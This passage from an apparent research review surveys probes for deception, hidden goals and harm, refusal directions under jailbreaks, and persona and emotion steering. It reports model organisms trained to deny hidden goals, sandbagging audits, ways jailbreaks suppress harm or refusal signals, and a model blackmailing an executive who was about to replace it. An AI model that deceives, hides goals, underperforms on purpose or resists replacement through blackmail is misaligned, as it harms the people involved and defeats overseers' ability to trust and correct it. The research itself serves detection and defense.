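A probe can also rank responses well on one dataset and fail on the next. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. After Kumar added varied styles to the training data, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on unfamiliar styles. The activations had therefore contained the information already, but the original probes had relied on features that changed with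 the style.

Kumar also checked whether the probes were only measuring how uncertain the model was about its next token. Removing the part of the signal that uncertainty could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes were not relying on uncertainty. Probes trained on one domain still failed on others, which Kumar attributes to activations being arranged differently across domains rather than to a badly chosen layer.

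Probes can also rely on shortcuts in the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer the same factual questions as an ordinary assistant and in the role of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Most earlier probes separated the false answers from the true ones quite well, but they could have done so by recognizing the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both the true and false answers after the character's prompt, so that probes could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart.

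They also built a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction. The user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]". These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
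| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenes | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements plus questions with a required wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two middle rows, on instructions and role-play, are the training sets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues developed the "Did you lie?" probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers that question about its previous reply. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance in the last column, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. The lowest scores suggest that the probes track something closer to obedience than to truth.

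The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' proposed fix. They took the statements used for the truth probe, added a third topic, and included questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so that truth no longer coincides with following instructions in the training data. The new probe did best on every test, but they had designed it with these confounders in mind. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for known confounders but still scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so some confounders remain unidentified.

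Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false claim may mislead a user whether the model is lying or playing a role. One could object that a model playing a flat-earther is acting, and that "the Earth is round" is the line that doesn't fit the role.

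A below-chance probe score can also suggest that a model has learned to hide the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how the probe's training data can produce the same score. In the paper's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
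| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the secret bit on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The two right-hand columns are identical there, so a probe for the prescribed answer would have exactly the same training data and come out exactly the same. With rivals, the columns are opposites. Every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for one label, it ranks incorrectly for the other, so on rival trials

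AUROC for the secret bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. A probe trained only on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. On the same activations, a probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the secret bit. This second probe had about twice as many training examples and may only have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt, but even a copy would show that the model had not erased the truth.

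Ally-trained probes don't always reverse. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, both perfectly accurate with allies. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Evidently, we can't predict how a probe will rank lies from its perfect accuracy on honest replies.

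### Misleading without saying anything false

Even a perfect truth probe might miss some deception, because a speaker can mislead people with true statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) illustrates this with the American court case of Samuel Bronston. When an examiner asked whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal Swiss account.

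Berger argues that a detector of false statements is too narrow, since an act is deceptive because of the false belief it causes. To test whether language models can deceive without saying anything false, Berger wrote 97 questions, each with three possible replies: one honest, one false and one misleading but not false. For a question about how manta rays move, the misleading reply was that the ray appears to fly by flapping its wings.

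When told to mislead without lying and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading reply 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B 67 times, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Mistral-7B did so only 22 times. At least some small models can therefore pick out a true but misleading reply on request, but this doesn't show that they would decide to use one unprompted.

Berger then trained two versions of each truth probe, one on true and false statements on their own and the other on true and false statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. Both versions were run on all three kinds of reply.

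| Model | Probe trained on | False replies flagged | Misleading replies flagged | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 65% | 83% | 19% |
| Gemma | Bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

All three probes trained on bare statements caught significantly fewer misleading replies than false ones, which supports the argument. But they still flagged misleading replies at least roughly twice as often as honest ones. The gap between misleading and false replies also depended on the training data. Among probes trained on dialogue, it remained significant only for Gemma's, and Mistral's flagged misleading replies more often than false ones.

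The improvement from dialogues may come from probes detecting evasive answers rather than deception. Some of the misleading replies didn't answer the question, while the honest and false replies answered directly. For example, the misleading reply to a question about what hippos eat described what most African predators hunt. Berger also gave the models prewritten replies in this experiment without asking them to deceive anyone. The results therefore show how probes classify misleading sentences, but not whether they can catch a model that is trying to mislead.

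Berger suggests that future probes instead target what the model represents its listener as believing. A detector could then flag replies that the model represents as giving the listener a false belief, even if the reply is true.

### Comparing answers with and without pressure

For ordinary lies, the main difficulty is establishing what the model believes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project with Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first asked a model a question in neutral terms. They then asked it again under pressure, for example by giving the model a role or threatening it with shutdown. If the two answers conflicted, they treated the second as a candidate lie. In one example, a model playing a family's publicist confirmed a relative's conviction when asked plainly, but denied it to a local resident who had heard rumors.

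A contradiction alone isn't enough to show deception, because a model's answers also vary by chance. Hopkins and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information about the task, which changed about 25% of the labels. The finished collection had about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and eight model families.

The detectors were Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter, not probes. Training used half of the lie types, and testing used the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without any training. Combining more datasets didn't help. Detectors transferred mainly between superficially similar settings, and one trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

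A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning. This doesn't show that it can examine its own beliefs, because it could have judged from the transcript alone, as an outside reader would. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had lied.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor transfer. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught models to pick whichever answer had a star beside it. The models then justified that answer with arguments about the subject and never mentioned the star. If the computation that produces the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the explanation is wrong but not deceptive. A model that is unsure may also switch to the user's opinion reflexively, without planning to mislead. And a model playing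 a publicist may represent different claims as true than it would outside that role. In such cases the activations may contain no conflict between belief and statement, so a detector trained on them would learn to recognize the setting instead.

### Models with no inner conflict

The same doubt applies to many of the models that researchers use to test lie detectors. These are often model organisms, models trained to have a known property, such as a secret they deny. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of them and found limited evidence that most of the models believed anything other than what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might only have learned to produce the sentence automatically.

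They therefore trained 13 new model organisms that write out their reasoning before they reply, so that the belief is visible. One had learned to treat every user as female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was a woman and chose the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the gender but should deny knowing it, and then did.

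Detectors based on activations or output probabilities were much worse at detecting these models' lies than lies requested by a prompt. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected beliefs that appear in the reasoning.

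Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these model organisms and one of their own. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, nearly all containing evidence of what was true, and each probe combined information from many layers and tokens. They then asked each model organism about its hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. Their most flexible probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997 in five of the eight models.

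This doesn't flatly contradict the earlier result, because the two studies used different metrics and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that were recognizable from the model's reasoning. They also report that a much simpler score did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. To compute it, they asked the model after each denial whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities of an admission and another denial. As in the logic task where a model always said YES, much of the information had reached the output scores without changing the reply.

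In the most striking comparison, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully. With the reasoning removed, the probes separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the two models had different weights, so the probes may have been detecting traces of fine-tuning instead. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found that a probe could detect such traces with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00, whatever the content of the training data. The comparisons within a single model organism are therefore better evidence that the probes detect false denials.

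One of those comparisons also shows a limit of lie detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with a 2% false positive rate. When free users asked about the same goal, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of those responses.

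The model may play a different character with free users, one with no hidden goal to deny. If so, the low score may correctly reflect the activations in that conversation. But an auditor who tested only the free tier would wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden goal.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that probes caught one hostile model nearly every time but mostly missed another that behaved almost identically. If a model represents its harmful conduct as good, a lie detector may have no conflict to find.

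Training a model to say false things doesn't necessarily remove the conflict, though. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China politically sensitive questions. The models sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes repeated an official falsehood. The probes separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest.

### When the detector flags honest conduct

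When a lie detector flags a reply that looks honest, it may have detected the kind of deception it was built to find. The reply's accuracy doesn't rule this out, because under the usual definition a lie can be true by accident. For example, a model lies if it wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says "Canberra" in order to mislead.

When a lie detector and a model's conduct disagree, there is often a more ordinary explanation than deception. Zolfaghari trained one version of each of five models on right answers and another on plausible wrong ones, but did not claim that the second version knew the right answers. Probes separated the two versions almost perfectly, but their AUROC fell to near chance on paraphrased questions. Treating these probes as dishonesty detectors would mean reporting deception in models that may not have intended to deceive. In a blind test in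 *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), deception probes flagged one deliberately underperforming model but also flagged harmless ones.

Before treating an alarm as evidence of a lie, a researcher should run the detector on replies from the same model that are known to be honest and that share the suspect reply's topic, style and instructions. If the detector flags those just as often, the alarm isn't evidence of lying. If it doesn't, it can help to ask the model the same question again without pressure to lie. A different answer makes a lie more likely, but a matching answer doesn't rule one out, because a model trained to deny something may do so in every setting.

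### When the detector is silent about deceptive conduct

If the model's conduct has demonstrably misled someone, a low probe score doesn't change that. The probe may have failed, or the model may never have represented its statement as false. Running the probe on known lies of the same kind, from the same model, can help tell which. If the probe misses those too, its low score is not evidence about whether the model represented the statement as false.

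If a lie detector catches other lies but misses one, the miss may reflect the model's state in that conversation. The probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.63 on one model organism's denials of its hidden goal, but 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. They take this as evidence that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal until the example made the goal apparent.

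The remedy depends on the kind of failure. Better training data may help a probe that misses lies. But if a model misleads people with true statements, or internally represents a harmful falsehood as true, evaluators need to test how its replies affect readers.

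## Refusal: recognizing harm without refusing, and refusing without recognizing harm

When a model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it and answered anyway. We can't tell which from the reply alone, so researchers have looked for separate internal signals of harm and refusal.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single activation direction controls refusal in many open chat models. *HARC* describes this direction as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

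Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two groups can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Even so, researchers often assumed that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness, and used it to predict whether a request was harmful.

### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognizing harm from refusing by studying the models' mistakes. Chat software adds a few tokens after a user's request to mark where it ends, and Zhao and colleagues had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without these tokens. They therefore also compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, where Arditi and colleagues had found their refusal direction.

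At each position, the researchers located one cluster of harmful requests that the model had refused and another of harmless requests that it had answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to each request that the model had handled wrongly.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful | Answered |
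| Harmless request, refused | Harmless | Refused |

Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, and those at the end of the prompt clustered by how the model responded. Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

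Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering couldn't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "No" if it couldn't and "Certainly", which normally opens a helpful reply, if it could.

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
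|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction produced a refusal in the ordinary test and "Certainly" in this one, so the direction can't work simply by promoting refusal words. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" even for harmful requests, where "No" is the wrong answer. Its effect on harmless requests is weaker evidence, because the model answered "No" to those without steering too.

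One reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words it has learned to use for refusals. They added that when the model isn't required to use particular answer words, the same steering can make it sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

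*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar separation in another model, OLMo-3. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while a score for moral judgment barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. Reblitz-Richardson then copied parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Refusals responded to a single harm direction, and copying more of the model's moral information had little further effect on them. This may not hold for other models. In a less thorough comparison, Llama's refusals depended on broader moral information, and the reasoning that GPT-OSS writes before it replies could lead it either to refuse or to comply.

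### The two mismatches

Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal let us distinguish two kinds of mistake. In one, the model represents a request as harmful but answers it. Zhao and colleagues found this with some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The refusal signal was low for jailbreaks overall, but the harmfulness signal was still high for some.

Latent Guard is a detector built on this signal. On one class of jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests.

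In the other kind of mistake, the model refuses a request that it represents as harmless. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the wording resembles requests it has learned to refuse. Its refusal signal would be high even though its harmfulness signal was low.

Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness signal. This seems to conflict with *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, in which such fine-tuning sharply rotated the harmfulness direction. Both results could be correct, since harmful and harmless requests can remain in separate clusters while the direction between them rotates.

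### Which signal fails?

*HARC*, published in July 2026, reports that jailbreaks can suppress either signal. The team compared three types of successful jailbreak, here labeled A, B and C. These are the results for a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompt | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful request | High | High | High |
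| Jailbreak A | High | Low | High |
| Jailbreak B | Negative | High | High |
| Jailbreak C | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

Only jailbreak A matches the case where a model recognizes harm but doesn't refuse. With B and C, the harm signal was missing when the model finished reading the prompt and appeared only while it was writing the answer. HARC interprets this as the model recognizing the harm too late to stop the reply.

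"Recognition" may be too strong a word. The team built the harm direction for replies by comparing harmful text with harmless text over the first 32 tokens. The model is already processing harmful text by then, so a direction that tracked only topic or vocabulary would also respond to it.

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, seems to give a different account. They trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones in five models, then applied the probes to seven types of jailbreak. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreak prompts as safe. In the last layers, they still classified some types as safe but classified others as harmful. The paper concludes that jailbreaks succeed by distorting the model's perception of harm, although it also reports successful prompts whose activations stayed near the cluster for harmful requests.

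Token position may explain much of this disagreement. He et al. read the activations at the end of the prompt, where Zhao et al. found that activations reflect the coming response. Four of the five models never complied with the plain harmful requests, and the fifth did so only 3% of the time. The labels "harmful" and "about to refuse" therefore almost always coincided in the training data, much like the secret bit and the prescribed answer in the ally-only training from the previous section.

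There is also direct evidence that these probes partly detect refusal. He et al. passed the probes' directions through the model's output table to see which words they promote. For two of the three kinds of probe, the "safe" end promoted words like "Sure" and the "harmful" end promoted words like "cannot". If the probes mostly detect refusal, a jailbreak that moves activations toward the "safe" region may only make the model more likely to answer. He et al. also caution that a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model relies on the separation between "safe" and "harmful" activations when it refuses.

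Both studies included jailbreak B, so their results can be partly checked against each other. In Llama 2, the probe classified B as harmful in the last layers, which agrees with HARC's high refusal signal but not with its negative harm signal. He and colleagues also found that models sometimes begin with a refusal and then answer anyway, which could explain how B succeeds despite a high refusal signal. The results for jailbreak A agree less well. The probe classified a similar version of A as harmful in the last layers, while HARC found a low refusal signal for A. The two studies used different models and different versions of the jailbreak, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

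In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated in later layers. A change along one direction there would also show up along the other, so it would be hard to tell from measurements at that layer which signal had changed.

Neither position nor layer fully explains what happens to the refusal signal during a reply. In an example from He and colleagues, the signal moved from refusal toward compliance as the model stopped refusing, but HARC reports a high refusal signal while models were giving harmful answers. The two teams built their directions from different tokens. This may explain the conflict, but neither study tests it.

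Some of the missing harm signals may also be artifacts of wording. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace built harmfulness directions from separate collections of harmful and harmless prompts. These directions reached an AUROC of about 0.9 even in a model that had barely begun training. When Maruyama and Pace reworded the test prompts without changing the meaning, the scores from early in training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. HARC's directions also come from two separate collections, so a jailbreak that rewords a request could lower the harm reading even if the model still recognizes the harm.

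A result from one model may not carry over to another, even one trained the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The rates at which two models failed to refuse each prompt had a correlation of 0.984 when the models came from the same pretraining run, and 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same data. This comparison didn't cover the models' activations, but it is a reason to check in more than one model which signal fails.

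### An analysis withdrawn by its own authors

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (September 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues investigated which signal fails when a request arrives in an altered text format. They gave four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and called the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap.

| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap (points) | Altered text: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap (points) |
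|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | 82 | 99% / 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | 81 | 91% / 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | 79 | 93% / 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | 37 | 91% / 63% | 28 |

A safety test that used only the altered harmful requests would give Llama the best score, although its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. The models could read the altered text, and they read the harmful and harmless requests about equally well, so a difference in comprehension doesn't explain the results.

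Llama's gap of zero has two possible explanations. The altered format may have damaged the model's representation of harm, so that it no longer differs between harmful and harmless requests. Or the representation may be intact but no longer affect refusal. In both cases the model would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often, so refusal rates can't show which explanation is correct.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a probe for harm on the plain requests and applied it to the altered ones. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models, which seemed to show that the representation was intact. But the test set contained altered versions of the requests used to train the probe. The two versions of a request have similar activations, so the probe could score well by recognizing individual requests. When they tested it on requests not used in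 training, its AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, and they withdrew the result. For comparison, request length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654.

The probe also fell short of a standard set by Arditi and colleagues, who chose their refusal direction by removing candidate directions and checking whether the model stopped refusing. Zhang and colleagues chose their direction only because it correlated with the labels. Even a good score on new requests would have shown only that harm could be decoded from the altered text.

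The lower scores suggest a damaged representation, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim this, because they had only 100 requests of each kind and had not run a causal test. One such test would copy the harm signal from a plain request into its altered version. If the model then refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones, the problem would be in the representation. If nothing changed, the model might have stopped using the signal, though the copy could also have missed the part that affects refusal.

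### Two diagnoses, two repairs

If the harm signal is intact but doesn't affect refusal, the fix is to connect the two. Latent Guard does this from outside the model by acting on the harm signal directly. *HARC* fine-tunes the model to activate both the harm and refusal signals on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones, before and during the reply.

In Llama-3.1-8B, HARC's training lowered the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43.0% to 9.2%. Refusals of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered jailbreak success to 15.7% but raised refusals of the safe prompts to 23.9%. But someone with access to the model's weights could undo HARC's connection between recognizing harm and refusing by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

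Connecting the signals helps much less when the harm signal is weak. HARC's training cut the success rate of jailbreak B from 47.0% to 6.0%, but that of C only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The team attributes this to the method strengthening an existing signal, which is weak in C because the model represents C as almost harmless before it replies. Latent Guard would probably have the same problem, since it also depends on the harm signal in the prompt.

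When the harm signal is damaged or missing, the model needs more or better safety data. When the HARC team added training on pairs of better and worse replies, the success rate of C in Llama fell to 6.0%, though refusals of the safe prompts rose to 10.0%. In Qwen, the same addition lowered C from 34% to 19% but raised B from 14% to 35%.

More safety training of the usual kind may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues followed Tülu 3 through three stages of post-training. Its harm gap grew from 20 to 46 points on altered text and from 55 to 80 on plain text, so the altered format reduced the gap by about 35 points both at the start and at the end. If the format damages the harm signal, the training data probably needs to include both harmful and harmless requests in that format. With only harmful examples, the model could learn to refuse any request in that format.

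The same distinction applies to harmless requests that a model refuses. If the harm signal is low, the model already represents the request correctly, and the fix is to keep other features, such as alarming words, from triggering a refusal. If the harm signal is high, the model should be trained on examples that teach it the request is harmless, because strengthening the link between harm and refusal would make the mistake more likely.

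## Persona, emotion and values: when trait readings and conduct differ

Researchers can count a model's refusals, but checking whether the model is altruistic, calm or principled is harder. These traits could refer to what the model chooses, how its text sounds, or what its activations represent. Each requires a different measurement, and the measurements don't always agree.

### Building a persona vector

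A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, usually a difference in means. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B in four steps:

1. They described the trait in a sentence and had another model write 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers.
2. Qwen answered each dilemma ten times, five times after an instruction to put others first and five times after an instruction to put self-interest first.
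3. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each answer's altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored less.
4. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, then subtracted the selfish average from the altruistic one.

If x is the resulting vector and a is the average activation over a new reply, the projection a·x measures how far the reply lies in the altruistic direction. The judge can also rate the reply's text. Steering with x shows whether the direction changes the model's behavior. Sun and Zhang also recorded the model's choices, such as how much money it gave away.

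Projections and ratings aren't independent here, because the judge helped select the examples that define the vector. Both rose together when the prompt encouraged altruism, but neither differed much between a selfish instruction and no instruction. Either the model is selfish by default, or the vector doesn't measure selfishness.

### Sounding generous and giving money

Sun and Zhang tested the vectors in economic games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. In the Apology Game, it has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back. In the Trust Game, any money it sends triples, and the other player decides how much to return. In the forgiveness tests, the other player had returned nothing the last time.

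| Steering towards | Game | Judge's rating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Dictator | Rose | Gift rose from $15 to $55 |
| Altruism | Apology | Tripled | Payment rose by 50% |
| Forgiveness | Trust, after a betrayal | Rose | Model sent less |
| Forgiveness | Paying to punish a cheater | Rose | Choices became less forgiving |

The Apology Game is weak evidence of a mismatch. A tripled rating and a 50% larger payment are on different scales, so we can't say that one grew too much or the other too little. The comparison also uses a steering strength of 5, while Sun and Zhang mostly stay at 3 or below because stronger steering makes the replies less coherent.

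The Trust Game result is more convincing because the rating and the choice moved in opposite directions. Under strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, it wrote more about the other player's difficulties and the possible return on the money. But someone can forgive a partner and still be careful with money, so the size of the transfer isn't a perfect measure of forgiveness either.

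Steering the model away from altruism beyond a strength of −2 unexpectedly made it offer more money in two of the games, although its ratings showed no clear increase. Selfishness may have its own direction instead of being the opposite of altruism, or the steering may have been too strong.

### Questionnaires, adjectives and fifty behaviors

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built steering vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B, including personality traits, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. How well a vector separated its positive and negative examples did not predict how well it steered the model (r = −0.045). This might be because the later layers respond weakly to some well-separated directions. With only 50 behaviors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a weak relationship remains possible.

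The result is also hard to interpret. Bas and Novak describe separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in judged trait scores in another. They measured steering success by the trait score after steering, not by the increase, so a trait the model shows anyway would count as well steered. Trait scores can also be high when the replies are damaged. Steered personality traits scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 the same model reached with a prompt, but across all behaviors, steering lowered coherence from about 88 to 49.

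Frising and Balcells (2025) report in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* that activation directions for the Big Five personality traits worked better as probes than as steering vectors. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then fitted directions that predicted the characters' scores from the model's activations. The directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait.

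Frising and Balcells then tried to steer extraversion. When the model had to pick the five statements that best described it from a list of ten, steering moved its choices from introverted statements to extraverted ones. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect in either direction. Open-ended replies hardly changed, though Frising and Balcells judged these by reading them, without a numerical score.

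The probing and steering results rely partly on different directions. The adjective test used directions fitted to the last token of the prompt, and steering with these was unreliable even on the list of statements. The direction that steered best came from activations averaged over the whole prompt. So part of the gap may depend on where in the text the researchers fitted the direction.

Steering can greatly change a model's questionnaire scores. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved a Llama model's score for one personality function from 81.6 without steering to as low as 39.7 and as high as 92.4. They limit their claims to the measured scores and the steering directions. This is sensible because a questionnaire measures a model's self-description, which can change without a change in behavior.

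### Traits a model shows by default or refuses to show

Steering can also fail because of the trait's starting level. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) sorted 53 traits in two open-weight models by their judged score without steering and their average gain at the strongest steering setting.

| Label | Score without steering | Gain from steering | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
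|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 70 | At most 10 | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | At most 10, or no usable vector | 1 | 6 |

A trait that already scores 95 can gain at most five points, so the gain from steering can be small even if the model has a direction for that trait. For natural traits, steering in the negative direction would be more informative, but the study did not test this systematically.

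All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness and ethical behavior, were natural in both models. But the judge rated the models' written answers about what they would do, for example if a teammate had stopped work before a deadline, so the scores are closer to self-descriptions than to records of conduct.

The trait "evil" was intractable in gpt-oss-20b for a different reason. The model refused to write any evil examples, so there were no positive examples to average when making a vector. Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a public version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original model. The original model's average evil score then reached 61.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44, which suggests that most replies were either very evil or hardly evil at all. In some replies, the model still returned to its safety policy in its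 written reasoning and then refused.

The standard method had therefore failed because the model would not produce examples, even though its activations could still support the behavior. Zeng and colleagues tried this transfer for only one trait, so we don't know whether it would work for the other five. They also did not compare the vector with random vectors of equal size, though a random vector seems unlikely to produce evil advice about a lost wallet, one of the test questions. The model also scored its own replies, which could bias the results.

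### Emotion probes and judges

Researchers have directly compared emotion probes with judges' ratings. The probes come from a method that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues described in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions, after removing directions that vary a lot in neutral text.

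These vectors can affect conduct. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovered that the executive about to replace it was having an affair, and it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this rate to 72%, and steering the other way lowered it to zero. Steering very strongly away from "calm" often made the model email the whole company about the affair instead. This didn't count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate alone would have made the model look better behaved than it was.

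Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used emotion probes to check whether the model represents more negative emotion than it expresses. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about the conversation ending. The probes scored emotion in the model's activations, and language-model judges scored the emotion expressed in its replies. Across seven measures, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is. Even for valence, one score accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other.

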